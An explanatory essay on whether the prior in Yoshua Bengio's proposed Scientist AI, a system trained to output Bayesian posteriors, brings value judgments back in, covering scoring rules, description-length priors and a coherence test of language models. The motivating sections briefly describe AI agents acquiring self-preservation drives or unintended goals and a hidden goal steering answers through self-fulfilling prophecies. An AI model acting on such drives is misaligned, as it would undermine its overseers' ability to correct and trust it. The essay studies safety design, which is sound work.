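# Does choosing a prior bring value judgments back into AI systems trained to infer the truth?

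## What is a latent-truth objective, and why does it need a prior?

A latent-truth objective is a way of training an AI system so that its best possible answer to a question is the probability that something is true, given the evidence. Statisticians call a fact latent when no observation shows it directly and it has to be inferred. In a trial, for example, jurors hear what a witness says and have to infer whether the defendant committed the crime. The large language models behind today's chatbots are instead trained first to predict the next word of human text, and then to produce outputs that earn a reward, often because human raters like them. This training favours a true answer only to the extent that people tend to write it or the reward happens to favour it.

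The main design of this kind is Scientist AI, from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues. Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build it, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* Scientist AI's training target is a Bayesian posterior, which is undefined until someone chooses a prior.

### Bayes' rule, with one laboratory report

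Suppose a laboratory reports that a new compound kills a certain bacterium. There are two hypotheses, a hypothesis being a candidate account of how the world produces the data: the compound works, or it doesn't. The prior is the probability each hypothesis gets before the report comes in. Say 10% for "works", since most candidate compounds fail. The likelihood is the probability that a hypothesis gives to the data. Say that a laboratory would publish such a report 80% of the time if the compound works, and 20% of the time if it doesn't (through contamination, luck or wishful analysis). Bayes' rule multiplies prior by likelihood for each hypothesis, then rescales the products so that they sum to one. The result is the posterior:

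posterior of H = (prior of H × likelihood of the data under H) ÷ (the sum of that product over all hypotheses)

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of the report | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The compound works | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| It does not work | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.69 |

The laboratory's report that the compound works has tripled the probability that it does, but that probability is still below 50%. Whether the compound works is the latent variable here, and the report is the only observation.

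Another reader who starts at 50% and accepts the same two likelihoods ends at 80%. A reader who starts at 10%, but thinks this laboratory would publish the claim 80% of the time whether or not it was true, stays at 10%. Both apply the rule correctly. The rule determines how to get from a prior to a posterior, but not which prior to start with.

### Scientist AI as proposed in 2025 and restated in 2026

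In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (February 2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed Scientist AI as an alternative to AI agents, which are systems that plan and act in pursuit of goals. They worried that a system trained to imitate people may pick up human drives such as self-preservation, and that one trained to maximise reward may end up with goals nobody intended. Scientist AI would only explain data and answer questions.

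The system had two parts. A world model generates theories about what causes what, and an inference machine answers questions by averaging the predictions of those theories, each weighted by its posterior probability. The game of Go shows why one might separate the two, since its rules fit on a page but playing it well takes a large neural network. The averaging is supposed to prevent overconfidence. If two theories explain the data equally well and only one predicts that an action will do harm, the system should report an intermediate probability of harm, whereas ordinary training methods might settle arbitrarily on one theory. Neural networks approximate the average because there are far more theories than any computer can list.

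The prior in this proposal favours short theories. A theory's probability falls exponentially with the number of bits needed to write it down "in some chosen language". Bengio and colleagues called the choice of language "an important question" but did not answer it, which was reasonable enough in a paper that set out to use no equations.

The equations came in mid-2026. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, reorganised the design around a single component, the Predictor, written Q. It takes a statement y and a context x and returns Q(y | x), an estimate of how probable y is given x. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives a toy case: the input is that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the output is 0.05. The designers train Q towards

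P_n(·) = P_0(· | D_n),

which is the prior P_0 updated on a fixed dataset D_n of n observations. The training objective penalises any departure of Q from P_n and reaches zero only when the two agree on every query. A helper component, the Explainer, proposes latent statements that might account for an observation, and Q assigns them probabilities.

Before the Predictor's answer is released, a guardrail estimates how much releasing it would raise the odds of an outcome the designers have marked as harmful. In LawZero's hypothetical example, a user asks whether certain steps would yield five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would. The guardrail estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to a designated harm, so the system abstains instead of giving the user the number.

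The hypotheses in the 2026 version are causal models, which one can think of as programs that compute each variable from its causes plus some random noise. A causal model that covers laboratories also covers how often they publish false reports, so a prior over causal models includes an assumption about how much to trust a source before any evidence about that source comes in. This was hard to see in the laboratory example because the 80% and 20% looked like separate inputs.

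The formal definition of P_0 requires only that every causal model have a probability above zero and that the noise variables be independent of one another. A very wide range of distributions satisfies both conditions. A remark after the definition adds that the prior is intended to be "broad and epistemically neutral", and gives a preference for short descriptions as an example.

No one has built any of this as a full-scale system yet. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, describes the safety argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions and offers no absolute guarantee.

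### "Someone wrote X" and "X is true"

Most of the text available for training is things people said, and people lie, joke, repeat rumours and get things wrong. The designers therefore want to rewrite the data before training, which they call contextualization. Direct measurements, proven theorems and the outputs of programs that someone actually ran go in as statements of fact. Everything else goes in as a communication act, a record that a particular source said something in a particular place at a particular time. One example in the 2026 paper is the claim, in the Flat Earth Society's list of frequently asked questions, that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards. The dataset would truthfully record that the society stated this in 2025. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), an overview for non-specialists, makes the same point with Ptolemy, who did write that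 the Sun revolves around the Earth, although it does not.

Contextualization alone would only give a clearer record of who said what. The second step is a requirement on training: whenever the system has to explain the observation that someone asserted X, the latent variables in the explanation must include "X is true". In a May 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that this forces the network to assign a probability to the underlying claim, even in fields such as psychology or history, where there are hardly any verified answers. Many people saying that the Earth is flat need not raise the probability that it is, because there may be a better explanation. For instance, they may belong to a group with a shared false belief, which fits with everything else on record about the planet. A user can ask about X in the factual form and get a probability for X itself, whereas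 a language model would return something closer to what a person would say about X.

Bengio and colleagues give requirements for contextualization but no finished algorithm, so we don't yet know how well it would sort real text. Even if it worked perfectly, the dataset would contain only people's claims about a contested question and measurements that bear on it, not the answer itself.

A latent-truth objective needs a prior because the data can fit equally well whether a disputed claim is true or false. A forecast of what people will write can be checked against what they later write, but a probability for a latent fact can't be checked directly. Suppose two causal models give the same probability to every record in the dataset. In one, the claim is true and people assert it because they noticed that it is. In the other, it is false and they assert it out of habit or self-interest. The likelihoods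 are equal, so they cancel in Bayes' rule, and the ratio of the two posteriors equals the ratio of the two priors. Fornasiere and colleagues describe this situation, saying that when two theories fit all past observations equally well, Scientist AI would leave the ambiguity unresolved and average over both. The prior then determines how much weight each theory gets relative to the other.

The prior also helps determine what the Predictor's answers mean, as well as how high its probabilities are. A network might learn to treat "X is true" as meaning something like "educated people would agree that X". The two often go together, and the training data might not separate them. Bengio and colleagues respond to this kind of worry by arguing that a divergent hidden meaning would require a longer and less unified account of all the paraphrases, measurements and contradictions in the data, so a prior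 that favors short descriptions would penalize it. That seems plausible, and they present it as a premise to test in experiments.

### Unique, given a prior

The 2025 proposal relies heavily for safety on each query having only one valid probability. If several answers satisfied the training objective equally well, a hidden goal could influence which one the system gave, for example by favouring one self-fulfilling prophecy over another. The mathematics gives a single answer except when a query assumes something to which the system assigns probability zero, because the formula then divides zero by zero.

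According to the 2026 paper, the posterior is uniquely defined once someone has fixed the prior, the dataset, the query and the class of models. The paper also acknowledges that P_n can be wrong if there is too little data, the class of models leaves out the truth, or the prior is bad. In this literature, "honest" means that only the prior, models and data determine the target, not that the target is right.

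So the "unique correct probability" is unique only for a given prior. In the laboratory example, it is 31% for someone who starts at 10% and 80% for someone who starts at 50%. More computing power would not bring these answers together, because it moves Q closer to P_n but doesn't change the distance between P_n and the world.

In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (ELK is the problem of "eliciting latent knowledge" from a model), Bengio (2025) introduced the target as the posterior "assuming somebody gives us a fairly uninformed flat prior". That posterior is unique, so the trained network has no leeway over the target, but whoever supplies the prior still does.

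### Three questions about the prior

The claim that a prior is just a technical input can be wrong in three ways, which discussions tend to conflate.

- **Can anyone specify the prior precisely?** A preference for simple hypotheses is a slogan until someone says how to measure simplicity and in what language.
- **Is the choice uncontested?** Reasonable people who understand the options might still choose different priors.
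- **Does the choice depend on non-epistemic values?** Epistemic values are standards for judging theories as theories, such as accuracy and simplicity. Non-epistemic values are moral, political or practical aims, such as avoiding harm. A choice is value-laden, in the sense used here, if it depends on aims of the moral, political or practical sort.

Whether a prior is precisely specified, whether people agree on it, and whether it reflects moral or practical aims are separate questions. A committee could fix one programming language, measure the length of every hypothesis in it and publish the whole procedure. The result would be precise, but a committee that preferred another language could still object. Two physicists can disagree about which of two theories is simpler without disagreeing about anything moral. And everyone might agree to give extra prior weight to hypotheses on which a new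 chemical is toxic, because everyone would rather be warned, but that probability would still have a practical aim built into it.

The question about values is especially relevant to Scientist AI because its proponents motivate the design by pointing to the difficulty of specifying values. Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it appears impossible to state formally the difference between morally right and wrong behaviour without listing every case. Fornasiere and colleagues call human values "notoriously difficult to specify, subject to revision, and far from universally shared". A system trained to infer the truth about the world seems to avoid this difficulty. Defining the probability that a compound kills a bacterium doesn't require a theory of what is good. Moral claims in the training text cause no special trouble either, because they are entered as records that someone made them.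 Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the design doesn't need a mathematical formula even for harm, because people describe the harm in ordinary language and the system spreads its probability over the possible readings. He said the resulting uncertainty makes the system more likely to reject a request.

Values enter the full system openly, at the guardrail. The 2026 paper says people must decide which event counts as harmful and how much added risk is acceptable, and calls these decisions normative. When asked after the talk who defines right and wrong, Bengio said this should be a social choice, hopefully a democratic one. The intended division is thus fairly clean, with facts in the Predictor and values in a separate layer that people can inspect and argue about.

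The division holds only if the prior P_0 belongs on the factual side. Bengio and colleagues list a neutral prior and dataset among the four ingredients of their safety argument, and they treat as out of scope the case where someone engineers the prior so that the posterior steers events towards harm. The ordinary case lies between a rigged prior and a perfectly neutral one. A well-meaning team has to pick some language for describing hypotheses and needs a reason for its choice.

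## What does proper scoring settle, and what does it leave open?

Training a system to give probabilities requires choosing both a prior and a formula for scoring its answers. The scoring formula looks like a purely technical choice. If choosing a prior were purely technical too, there would be little reason to worry that it brings values into the Predictor.

A scoring rule takes a probability forecast and the event that followed, and returns a number, which here is a penalty. The rule is proper if forecasters who believe that an event has probability p minimize their expected penalty by reporting p, and strictly proper if p is the only report that does so. Under a strictly proper rule, as Gneiting and Raftery (2005) explain in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, forecasters have no incentive to report anything except their actual judgement.

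Some natural rules fail this test. Suppose the penalty is the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for rain and 0 for no rain. Someone who thinks rain is 70% likely and reports a probability of q expects a penalty of 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q, or 0.7 − 0.4q. This is lowest when q is 1, so the forecaster does best by claiming to be certain. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist’s Guide to Epistemic Utility*, gives an odder case, in which a ball is drawn from an urn holding one red, one green and one blue ball. Whichever ball comes out, a person who gives each colour a probability of zero gets a total penalty of 1, while someone who gives each colour one third gets 4/3.

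### The Brier score and the log score

The Brier score squares the distance. If the true belief is p and the report is q, the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term doesn't depend on the report. Misreporting therefore costs exactly (q − p)², which is zero only when q = p.

The log score charges −ln q if the event happens and −ln(1 − q) if it doesn't. Subtracting the expected penalty of an honest report from that of a report q leaves

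p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is never negative, because ln t is at most t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. Substituting t = q/p in one term and t = (1 − q)/(1 − p) in the other shows that the negative of the divergence is at most (q − p) + (p − q), which is zero, with equality only when q = p.

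For the forecaster who believes that rain is 70% likely, the expected penalties are:

| Reported probability | Plain distance | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 | infinite |

70% is the best report under both the Brier and log scores, but the two scores penalize other reports differently. Under the Brier score, 50% and 90% are equally bad. Under the log score, the extra penalty for reporting 90% is almost twice that for reporting 50%, and the penalty for a false claim of certainty is infinite.

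### Infinitely many rules, and the decisions behind them

Proper scoring doesn't determine which of these two rules to use, and infinitely many other rules are also strictly proper. Any smooth arch over the interval from 0 to 1, curved everywhere, gives one. The penalties for a report q come from the straight line that touches the arch at q. The line's height at 1 is the penalty if the event happens, and its height at 0 is the penalty if it doesn't. For someone who believes the event has probability p, the expected penalty is the line's height at p. The line lies above the arch everywhere except at q, so the expected penalty is lowest when the line touches the arch at p, which means reporting p. The arch p(1 − p) gives the Brier score. Gneiting and Raftery prove that, under mild conditions, every strictly proper rule comes from a curve of this kind.

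For yes/no events, a 1989 theorem by the statistician Mark Schervish explains how proper scoring rules differ. Suppose a gardener covers the plants whenever the probability of frost exceeds some threshold θ. The right threshold depends on how bad each mistake is. If leaving the plants out in a frost is 99 times as bad as covering them needlessly, θ should be 1%. A forecast can be scored on this decision alone, with a penalty of 2θ for a false alarm and 2(1 − θ) for a missed frost. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) states the theorem in these terms: apart from technical exceptions, every proper rule adds up such penalties over all thresholds, with weights that differ from rule to rule.

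*A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) shows that weighting all thresholds equally gives the Brier score. If there is no frost, a forecast of x triggers a false alarm at every threshold θ below x, and adding up the penalty of 2θ from 0 to x gives x². If there is a frost, the penalties for misses add up to (1 − x)². For the log score, the weights are proportional to 1/(θ(1 − θ)), so a threshold of 1% counts about 25 times as much as a threshold of 50%.

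Putting all the weight on 50% gives the ordinary error rate, which is proper but not strictly proper because it depends only on which side of 50% a forecast falls. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, show that the error rate can therefore fail to distinguish between ways of combining forecasts. Averaging forecasts of 0.3 and 0.8 gives 0.55 and multiplying their odds gives 0.63, but both lead to the same decision at a 50% threshold.

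Choosing a rule therefore amounts to taking a view about which decisions matter. The economist Reinhard Selten, whom Dimitriadis and colleagues quote, objected that the log score treats giving zero probability to something extremely improbable as "an unforgivable sin", which he called an unacceptable value judgment. In the log score's favor, *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* finds that it ranks forecasters better than the Brier score does, and that in many situations it is the least distorted when forecasters don't value points linearly.

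Two strictly proper scoring rules can rank the same forecasters differently. Dimitriadis and colleagues compared day-ahead forecasts of solar flares from 2016 and 2017. The Korean Space Weather Agency beat Trinity College Dublin on the Brier score, 0.184 to 0.193, where lower is better. Trinity won on the log score, with a penalty of 0.587 against an infinite penalty for the Korean agency. They conclude that there is no obvious reason to prefer one strictly proper rule to all others.

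Philosophers also disagree about which strictly proper scoring rule to use. According to Levinstein, many who want a purely epistemic measure of accuracy hold that a single rule is correct, usually the Brier score, while others let the rule reflect a person's own epistemic values. Levinstein thinks the right rule depends on the decisions a person expects to face. So strict propriety is a precise requirement, but it doesn't pick out one rule, and at least one serious account of how to choose among the rules explicitly appeals to practical concerns.

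### Where a limited network makes its errors

If the network had unlimited capacity, this dispute would make no difference to the trained system. Every strictly proper scoring rule is optimized by the same probabilities, so a network that can represent the right probability for every query would learn the same answers under any of them. Real networks have limited capacity and must make some errors, and the choice of scoring rule affects which ones.

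Suppose training has narrowed the options to two networks, each perfect except for one of the errors below. One error concerns a routine question and the other a rare danger.

| Error | Extra Brier penalty | Extra log penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Reports 60% on the routine question, where the posterior is 50% | 0.0100 | 0.020 |
| Reports 1% for the danger, where the posterior is 5% | 0.0016 | 0.041 |

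Training on the Brier score selects the network that understates the danger, while training on the log score selects the one that is wrong about the routine question. Schervish's theorem explains the difference. A wrong probability harms only decisions whose threshold lies between it and the right probability, and *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) expresses the extra penalty as a weighted sum over those thresholds. The log score gives each threshold between 1% and 5% far more weight than the Brier score does.

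How often each kind of question comes up in training matters just as much. If the danger question had more than about six times the weight of the routine one, the Brier score would also select the network that gets the danger right. If the routine question had more than about twice the weight of the danger question, the log score would instead select the network that understates the danger.

Bengio and colleagues address this weighting in Requirement 5.17 of the 2026 paper. They define the training objective, J, as an average of the losses on individual queries, weighted by how often each query is sampled in training. Queries about whether releasing an answer would cause the designated harm must receive a minimum share of the weight. They call this minimum a design parameter and require only that it be above zero.

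Training involves a moral choice here, because someone has to decide which outcomes count as harmful before anyone can identify the queries relevant to safety. That choice affects where the network is accurate but doesn't change the posterior it is trained to approximate. Giving those queries extra weight in training pulls the harm estimates closer to the posterior, whether that raises or lowers them. In contrast, giving extra prior probability to hypotheses on which a chemical is toxic raises the posterior itself, so even a network with unlimited capacity would output the higher figure.

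### Changing the rule and changing the prior

The best answer depends on the reader's prior but not on whether the Brier score, the log score or another strictly proper rule is used. In the laboratory example from the previous section, it is 31% for the reader who starts at 10% and 80% for the reader who starts at 50%.

Proper scoring also doesn't help decide between the two readers, because both are reporting honestly and each expects the other to score worse. Under the log score, the reader at 80% expects an answer of 31% to score 0.52 worse than their own, and the reader at 31% expects an answer of 80% to score 0.57 worse.

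For weather forecasts, time resolves such disagreements. We can score each forecast by whether it rained, without knowing the true probability of rain, and after a few hundred days one forecaster usually has the better total. We can't score predictions about a latent fact this way because we never observe the outcome.

The objective J therefore can't be an ordinary score on latent facts. Requirement 3.34 specifies only that J is zero at P_n and nowhere else, not its exact formula. One candidate is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between P_n's answer and Q's answer, averaged over queries, which the derivation above shows to be zero only when the two agree. Such a formula scores Q against P_n, as a forecaster is scored against the actual weather. P_n is the prior P_0 updated on the data, so J depends on P_0. If the designers replace P_0, a network can go from a perfect score to a poor one without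 changing its answers.

If a designer tries to get around this by simulating outcomes, the network learns the prior used in the simulation. The designer could draw hypotheses from the prior, simulate a world from each, and score the network on latent facts, which are known because the simulation produced them. Out of 100 compounds simulated under the 10% prior, 10 work and 90 don't. The laboratory reports success for 8 of the compounds that work and 18 of those that don't, so the network learns that a compound with a reported success has an 8 in 26, or 31%, chance of working. Under the 50% prior, 40 of the 50 compounds with reported successes work, so the network learns a probability of 80%. In both cases, proper scoring correctly rewards the network for matching the simulated frequencies, but those frequencies depend on the designer's prior.

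### Checking consistency without knowing the answers

Without labels, designers can still check whether latent probabilities are coherent, meaning that they obey the rules of probability. For example, the chances of rain and no rain must add up to 100%.

The case for coherence can rest on scoring. A forecaster who gives 60% to rain and 60% to no rain gets a total Brier penalty of 0.52 whether or not it rains, while giving 50% to each would bring a penalty of 0.50 in either case. The statistician Bruno de Finetti made this kind of argument with the Brier score, and Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, in *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*, give conditions under which other strictly proper rules can replace it.

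For a system that reasons about hidden facts, the most relevant rule is the law of total probability:

P(X) = the sum, over every possible state z of the hidden fact, of P(z) × P(X given z).

Scientist AI's Predictor can answer a question directly, or it can average over latent statements that the Explainer proposes. If its answers match P_n, the two routes agree, so any gap between them is evidence of an error. Bengio and colleagues describe training as driven by the removal of such inconsistencies.

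Removing them all would still leave the choice of prior open. The reader who starts at 10% should expect a favourable laboratory report with probability 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26, and the reader who starts at 50% should expect one with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50. Both satisfy the law exactly, as does anyone else who starts from a genuine probability distribution and updates it correctly, however strange their opinions.

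In October, Potash (2026, *Latent Coherence*) tested the coherence of seven current language models, which have had no training of this kind. In one item, three sources report on whether a textile plant will close. The prompt gives a base rate of 30%, accuracy rates of 85% for careful sources and 55% for careless ones, and the past records of some of the sources. In separate calls, the model estimates the probability that the plant will close, the probability that one newspaper is careful, and the probability of closure if the newspaper is careful or careless. The correct probability that the newspaper is careful is 0.258, and the correct probability of closure is 0.114 if it is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. These combine to 0.307, which is also the correct direct answer.

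Other items asked which of three faults a machine had, or whether a chain of linked claims was true. Every model received the same 1,590 prompts. Potash used log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), to measure the gap between a model's direct answer and the answer implied by its own components. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. Some items came in three wordings, so Potash could estimate how much of the gap persists when the phrasing changes.

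| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Error against the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

On average, the two most coherent models were within about two percentage points of their own implied answers. Gemini and GLM had the same average gap, but GLM's came mostly from changes in wording, so averaging several attempts would help. Gemini's inconsistencies largely remained when the questions were reworded. The estimates of how much inconsistency remains after rewording come from only 57 items and have wide margins of error. For Opus, Grok and GLM, they are statistically indistinguishable from zero.

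Inconsistency was a useful warning sign. Within every model, larger gaps between its two answers went with larger errors, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Part of this is automatic, since two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. The gap alone also isn't enough to determine which answer to trust. When Gemini's two answers disagreed, its direct answer was usually the worse one, while for Haiku and DeepSeek it was usually the answer built from components.

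Small gaps were much weaker evidence of accuracy. GPT-6.1 Sol's average error was about four times its average gap. The items had correct answers only because Potash had fixed the base rates and the reliability of the sources when generating them. The models' direct answers were off by an average of 0.09 in log-odds when the prompt stated these numbers, and by 0.69 when it described them only in words. Potash notes that the larger error partly reflects how models turn words like "usually" into numbers. One model might take "most sources are careful" to mean 60% and another 80%. Both could then pass every consistency check while giving different answers about the plant.

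## How is a description-length prior built, and how much depends on the language?

A prior can't give infinitely many hypotheses the same probability, because any fixed amount above zero would add up to infinity. A description-length prior instead bases each hypothesis's probability on the number of bits needed to write it down, and each extra bit halves that probability.

### From lengths to probabilities

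Halving the weight for each extra bit doesn't keep the total finite. There are 2^L strings of length L, so if each got a weight of 2^(-L), the weights at every length would sum to 1 and the total over all lengths would be infinite. The standard solution is a prefix code, in which no codeword is the beginning of another. For example, four hypotheses could have the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111. A reader who sees a 0 at the start knows the codeword is complete, because no other codeword starts with 0. The weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which sum to 1. Each weight is also the chance of producing that codeword by tossing a fair coin for every bit.

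If each codeword of L bits gets weight 2^(-L), the Kraft inequality guarantees that the weights in any prefix code sum to at most 1. Each codeword can be read as the start of a binary fraction between 0 and 1. The codeword 10, for example, covers every fraction that begins 0.10, which is the stretch from 1/2 to 3/4. A codeword of L bits covers a stretch of length 2^(-L). Two stretches could overlap only if one codeword began with the other, which a prefix code rules out, so the lengths sum to at most 1. If the weights sum to less than 1, dividing each by the total gives a proper prior.

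*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) emphasises that short descriptions are therefore scarce. At most 2^k hypotheses can have descriptions of k bits or fewer, so at most 1,024 can have descriptions of ten bits or fewer. A language that gives some hypotheses short descriptions has to give others long ones.

For any list of lengths that satisfies the inequality, there is also a prefix code with those lengths. Almost any prior therefore corresponds to some code, in which a hypothesis of probability p takes about −log2 p bits. The reader who gave 10% to "the compound works" and 90% to "it does not" was in effect using a language in which the first claim takes 3.3 bits and the second 0.15. Even a prior that treats a finite set of hypotheses equally corresponds to a code that gives each one the same number of bits. So a preference for short descriptions rules out very few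 priors until someone specifies the language.

### Solomonoff's prior and minimum description length

In 1964 the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed taking all computer programs as the hypotheses. Imagine a universal machine, one that can run any program, and feed it coin tosses as its program. The prior probability of some data x is the chance that the output begins with x:

P(x) = the sum of 2^(-|p|) over all programs p whose output begins with x,

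where |p| is the length of p in bits. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, credits Leonid Levin with making the idea rigorous around 1970, and shows that choosing the machine amounts to choosing the weights.

No one can compute this prior exactly. The underlying obstacle is that no computable method can learn every computable pattern, a result the philosopher Hilary Putnam published a year before Solomonoff's paper. For any computable method, we can construct a sequence in which each bit has a value to which the method gives a probability of at most 50%. The sequence is computable because the method is, yet the method never learns it. Any real system can therefore only approximate Solomonoff's prior or use a smaller set of hypotheses.

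Minimum description length, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978 and Peter Grünwald set out at book length in 2007, uses the same lengths to pick a single winner. It chooses the hypothesis H that minimises

L(H) − log2 P(D | H),

the bits needed to write the hypothesis plus the bits needed to write the data D with its help. This sum is the negative logarithm of 2^(-L) times the likelihood, so the winner is also the hypothesis with the highest posterior. Scientist AI would keep the losers as well, since it averages over hypotheses.

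### What Scientist AI's designers have specified

In 2024 Bengio described the hypotheses as computer programs of any size, with a prior proportional to 2^(-L), where L is the program's length in a language still to be chosen. The 2025 paper kept the exponential rule and again did not specify the language.

The 2025 paper also describes a penalty on theories that take a lot of computation to use. A network with limited computing power will underestimate how well such theories fit the data. Bengio and colleagues give the example of quantum physics, whose equations are compact but impractical to solve for large molecules. The trained system would rely on chemistry there, although chemistry takes longer to write down. This penalty comes from the network's approximation and not from P_0, but it would affect the answers that users see.

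In 2026 Bengio and colleagues said more about the language that a "description-length-biased" prior would use to measure causal models. It consists of natural language, mathematics and computer code, with no limit on length. They argue that this language can express every known scientific model. That seems right, but the paper gives no rule for determining how many bits a model takes.

### What a programmer would still need to know

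Computing P_0 requires first deciding how to weight English, mathematics and code against one another. Suppose the opening bits of every description specify which of the three it uses. If English gets half of the total probability, specifying English takes one bit. If it gets a thousandth, specifying English takes about ten bits, and the odds of any English hypothesis against a rival written in code fall by a factor of about 500, assuming code's share stays the same.

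A description-length prior also needs a rule for how precisely to encode numbers. A causal model in which every newspaper has its own error rate contains one number per newspaper, and *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* points out that the length of such a model grows with the bits spent on each number. If one hypothesis needs one more number than its rival, encoding that number with 4 bits, a precision of one part in 16, makes the hypothesis 16 times less probable. Using 10 bits makes it 1,024 times less probable. Work on minimum description length often lets the precision grow with the data, at roughly half of log2 n bits per number for n observations, or about 5 bits for 1,000 observations. A prior built that way would change with the size of the dataset, but Scientist AI's prior is supposed to be set before the data arrive.

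Different programs can describe the same world. Bengio and colleagues count them as separate causal models, several of which can be true at once, and expect the system to learn which ones are equivalent. In their example, one model derives a mass in pounds from the mass in kilograms, another does the reverse, and no data could distinguish the two. Suppose eight equivalent programs take 15 bits each. Adding their weights, as Solomonoff's formula does, gives 8 × 2^(-15), the weight of a single 12-bit program. Counting only the shortest gives 2^(-15). The 2026 paper doesn't choose between these rules.

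Even a toy version requires many such decisions. In *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, Ozelim and Zenil (2026) built a complete description-length prior for a machine that has five instructions and moves along a tape of zeros and ones, flipping them. They ran all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions. To get a usable prior, they also had to cap the running time at 1,024 steps and the tape at 128 cells, discard programs that never stop, and decide whether slow programs should count for less. For one type of task they weighted programs by length alone, and for others they also penalized running time.

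The resulting prior had an unintended bias towards zeros. The tape starts out filled with zeros, so printing a zero takes less work than printing a one, and the prior gave a probability of only 0.278 to the first output bit being a one. Ozelim and Zenil judged this to be an accident of the machine and removed it by making the prior symmetric between zeros and ones. That judgment was easy because nothing about the tasks gave a reason to expect more zeros. In a prior over causal models of the whole world, it would be much harder to tell an accident of the language from a reasonable expectation.

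### A version with hypotheses in English

Barber, Young and colleagues (2025), in *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty*, tried the idea with hypotheses written in English. They used Mini-ARC, a set of puzzles in which a solver has to work out the rule that transforms small coloured grids from a few before-and-after examples. GPT-4 proposed six rules per puzzle, such as "Objects propagate vertically up and down until blocked." The researchers measured each rule's length in tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process, and multiplied a simplicity score by the share of grid cells the rule got right.

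The simplicity score fell linearly from 1 for the shortest rule on the list to 0 for the longest, rather than following 2^(-L). The longest rule therefore got no weight however well it fitted, though adding an even longer rule would have given it some. For example, rules of 20, 30 and 40 tokens score 1, 0.5 and 0. Removing the 40-token rule lowers the 30-token rule's score to 0.

One reason to avoid the exponential formula here is that it penalizes length so heavily. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, about the size of GPT-4's, and the same number of bits for each, one token takes 16.6 bits. A single extra token would then make a rule 100,000 times less probable, and nearly all the prior probability would go to whichever rule GPT-4 happened to phrase in the fewest tokens. A code that gives common words fewer bits would reduce this effect, but someone would then have to decide how common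 each word is and whose writing to base that on.

One puzzle shows how much the wording mattered. The correct transformation moved an object to the centre of the grid, and GPT-4 proposed several rules that meant roughly that. A comparison method with no preference for short rules gave the same weight, 0.198, to "Objects moved from original location to grid center, maintaining pattern" and "Objects repositioned into central '+' shape". The length-based method gave them 0.265 and 0.021, a thirteenfold difference. The second rule could count as longer because the lengths included GPT-4's notes on individual objects. Both methods still solved this puzzle. On the other two puzzles that Barber and colleagues report, the length-based method got 64% and 60% of cells right, while the comparison method got 48% and 64%. This is too little evidence to show that either method is better. They acknowledge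 that their results are sensitive to how the text is split into tokens.

### Three bits

A small difference in description length can decide the answer about a latent fact. Suppose ten websites all report that a solvent is toxic. Under hypothesis T, 10% of solvents are toxic, and all ten sites call exactly those solvents toxic. Under hypothesis S, 10% of solvents are also toxic, but the first site calls a tenth of all solvents toxic without checking, and the other nine copy it. Both hypotheses give the ten matching reports a probability of 10%, so the likelihoods cancel.

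In language A, T takes 12 bits and S takes 15. In language B it is the other way round.

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of T | 12 bits | 15 bits |
| Length of S | 15 bits | 12 bits |
| Prior odds, T to S | 8 to 1 | 1 to 8 |
| Posterior probability of T | 8/9 | 1/9 |
| Probability that the solvent is toxic | 90% | 20% |

The solvent is certainly toxic if T is true and has the usual 10% chance of being toxic if S is true, so in language A the last row is 8/9 × 1 + 1/9 × 0.1, or 0.9. A guardrail that blocked anything with more than a 50% chance of toxicity would block the solvent in language A but allow it in the other language, even though both systems follow a description-length prior exactly.

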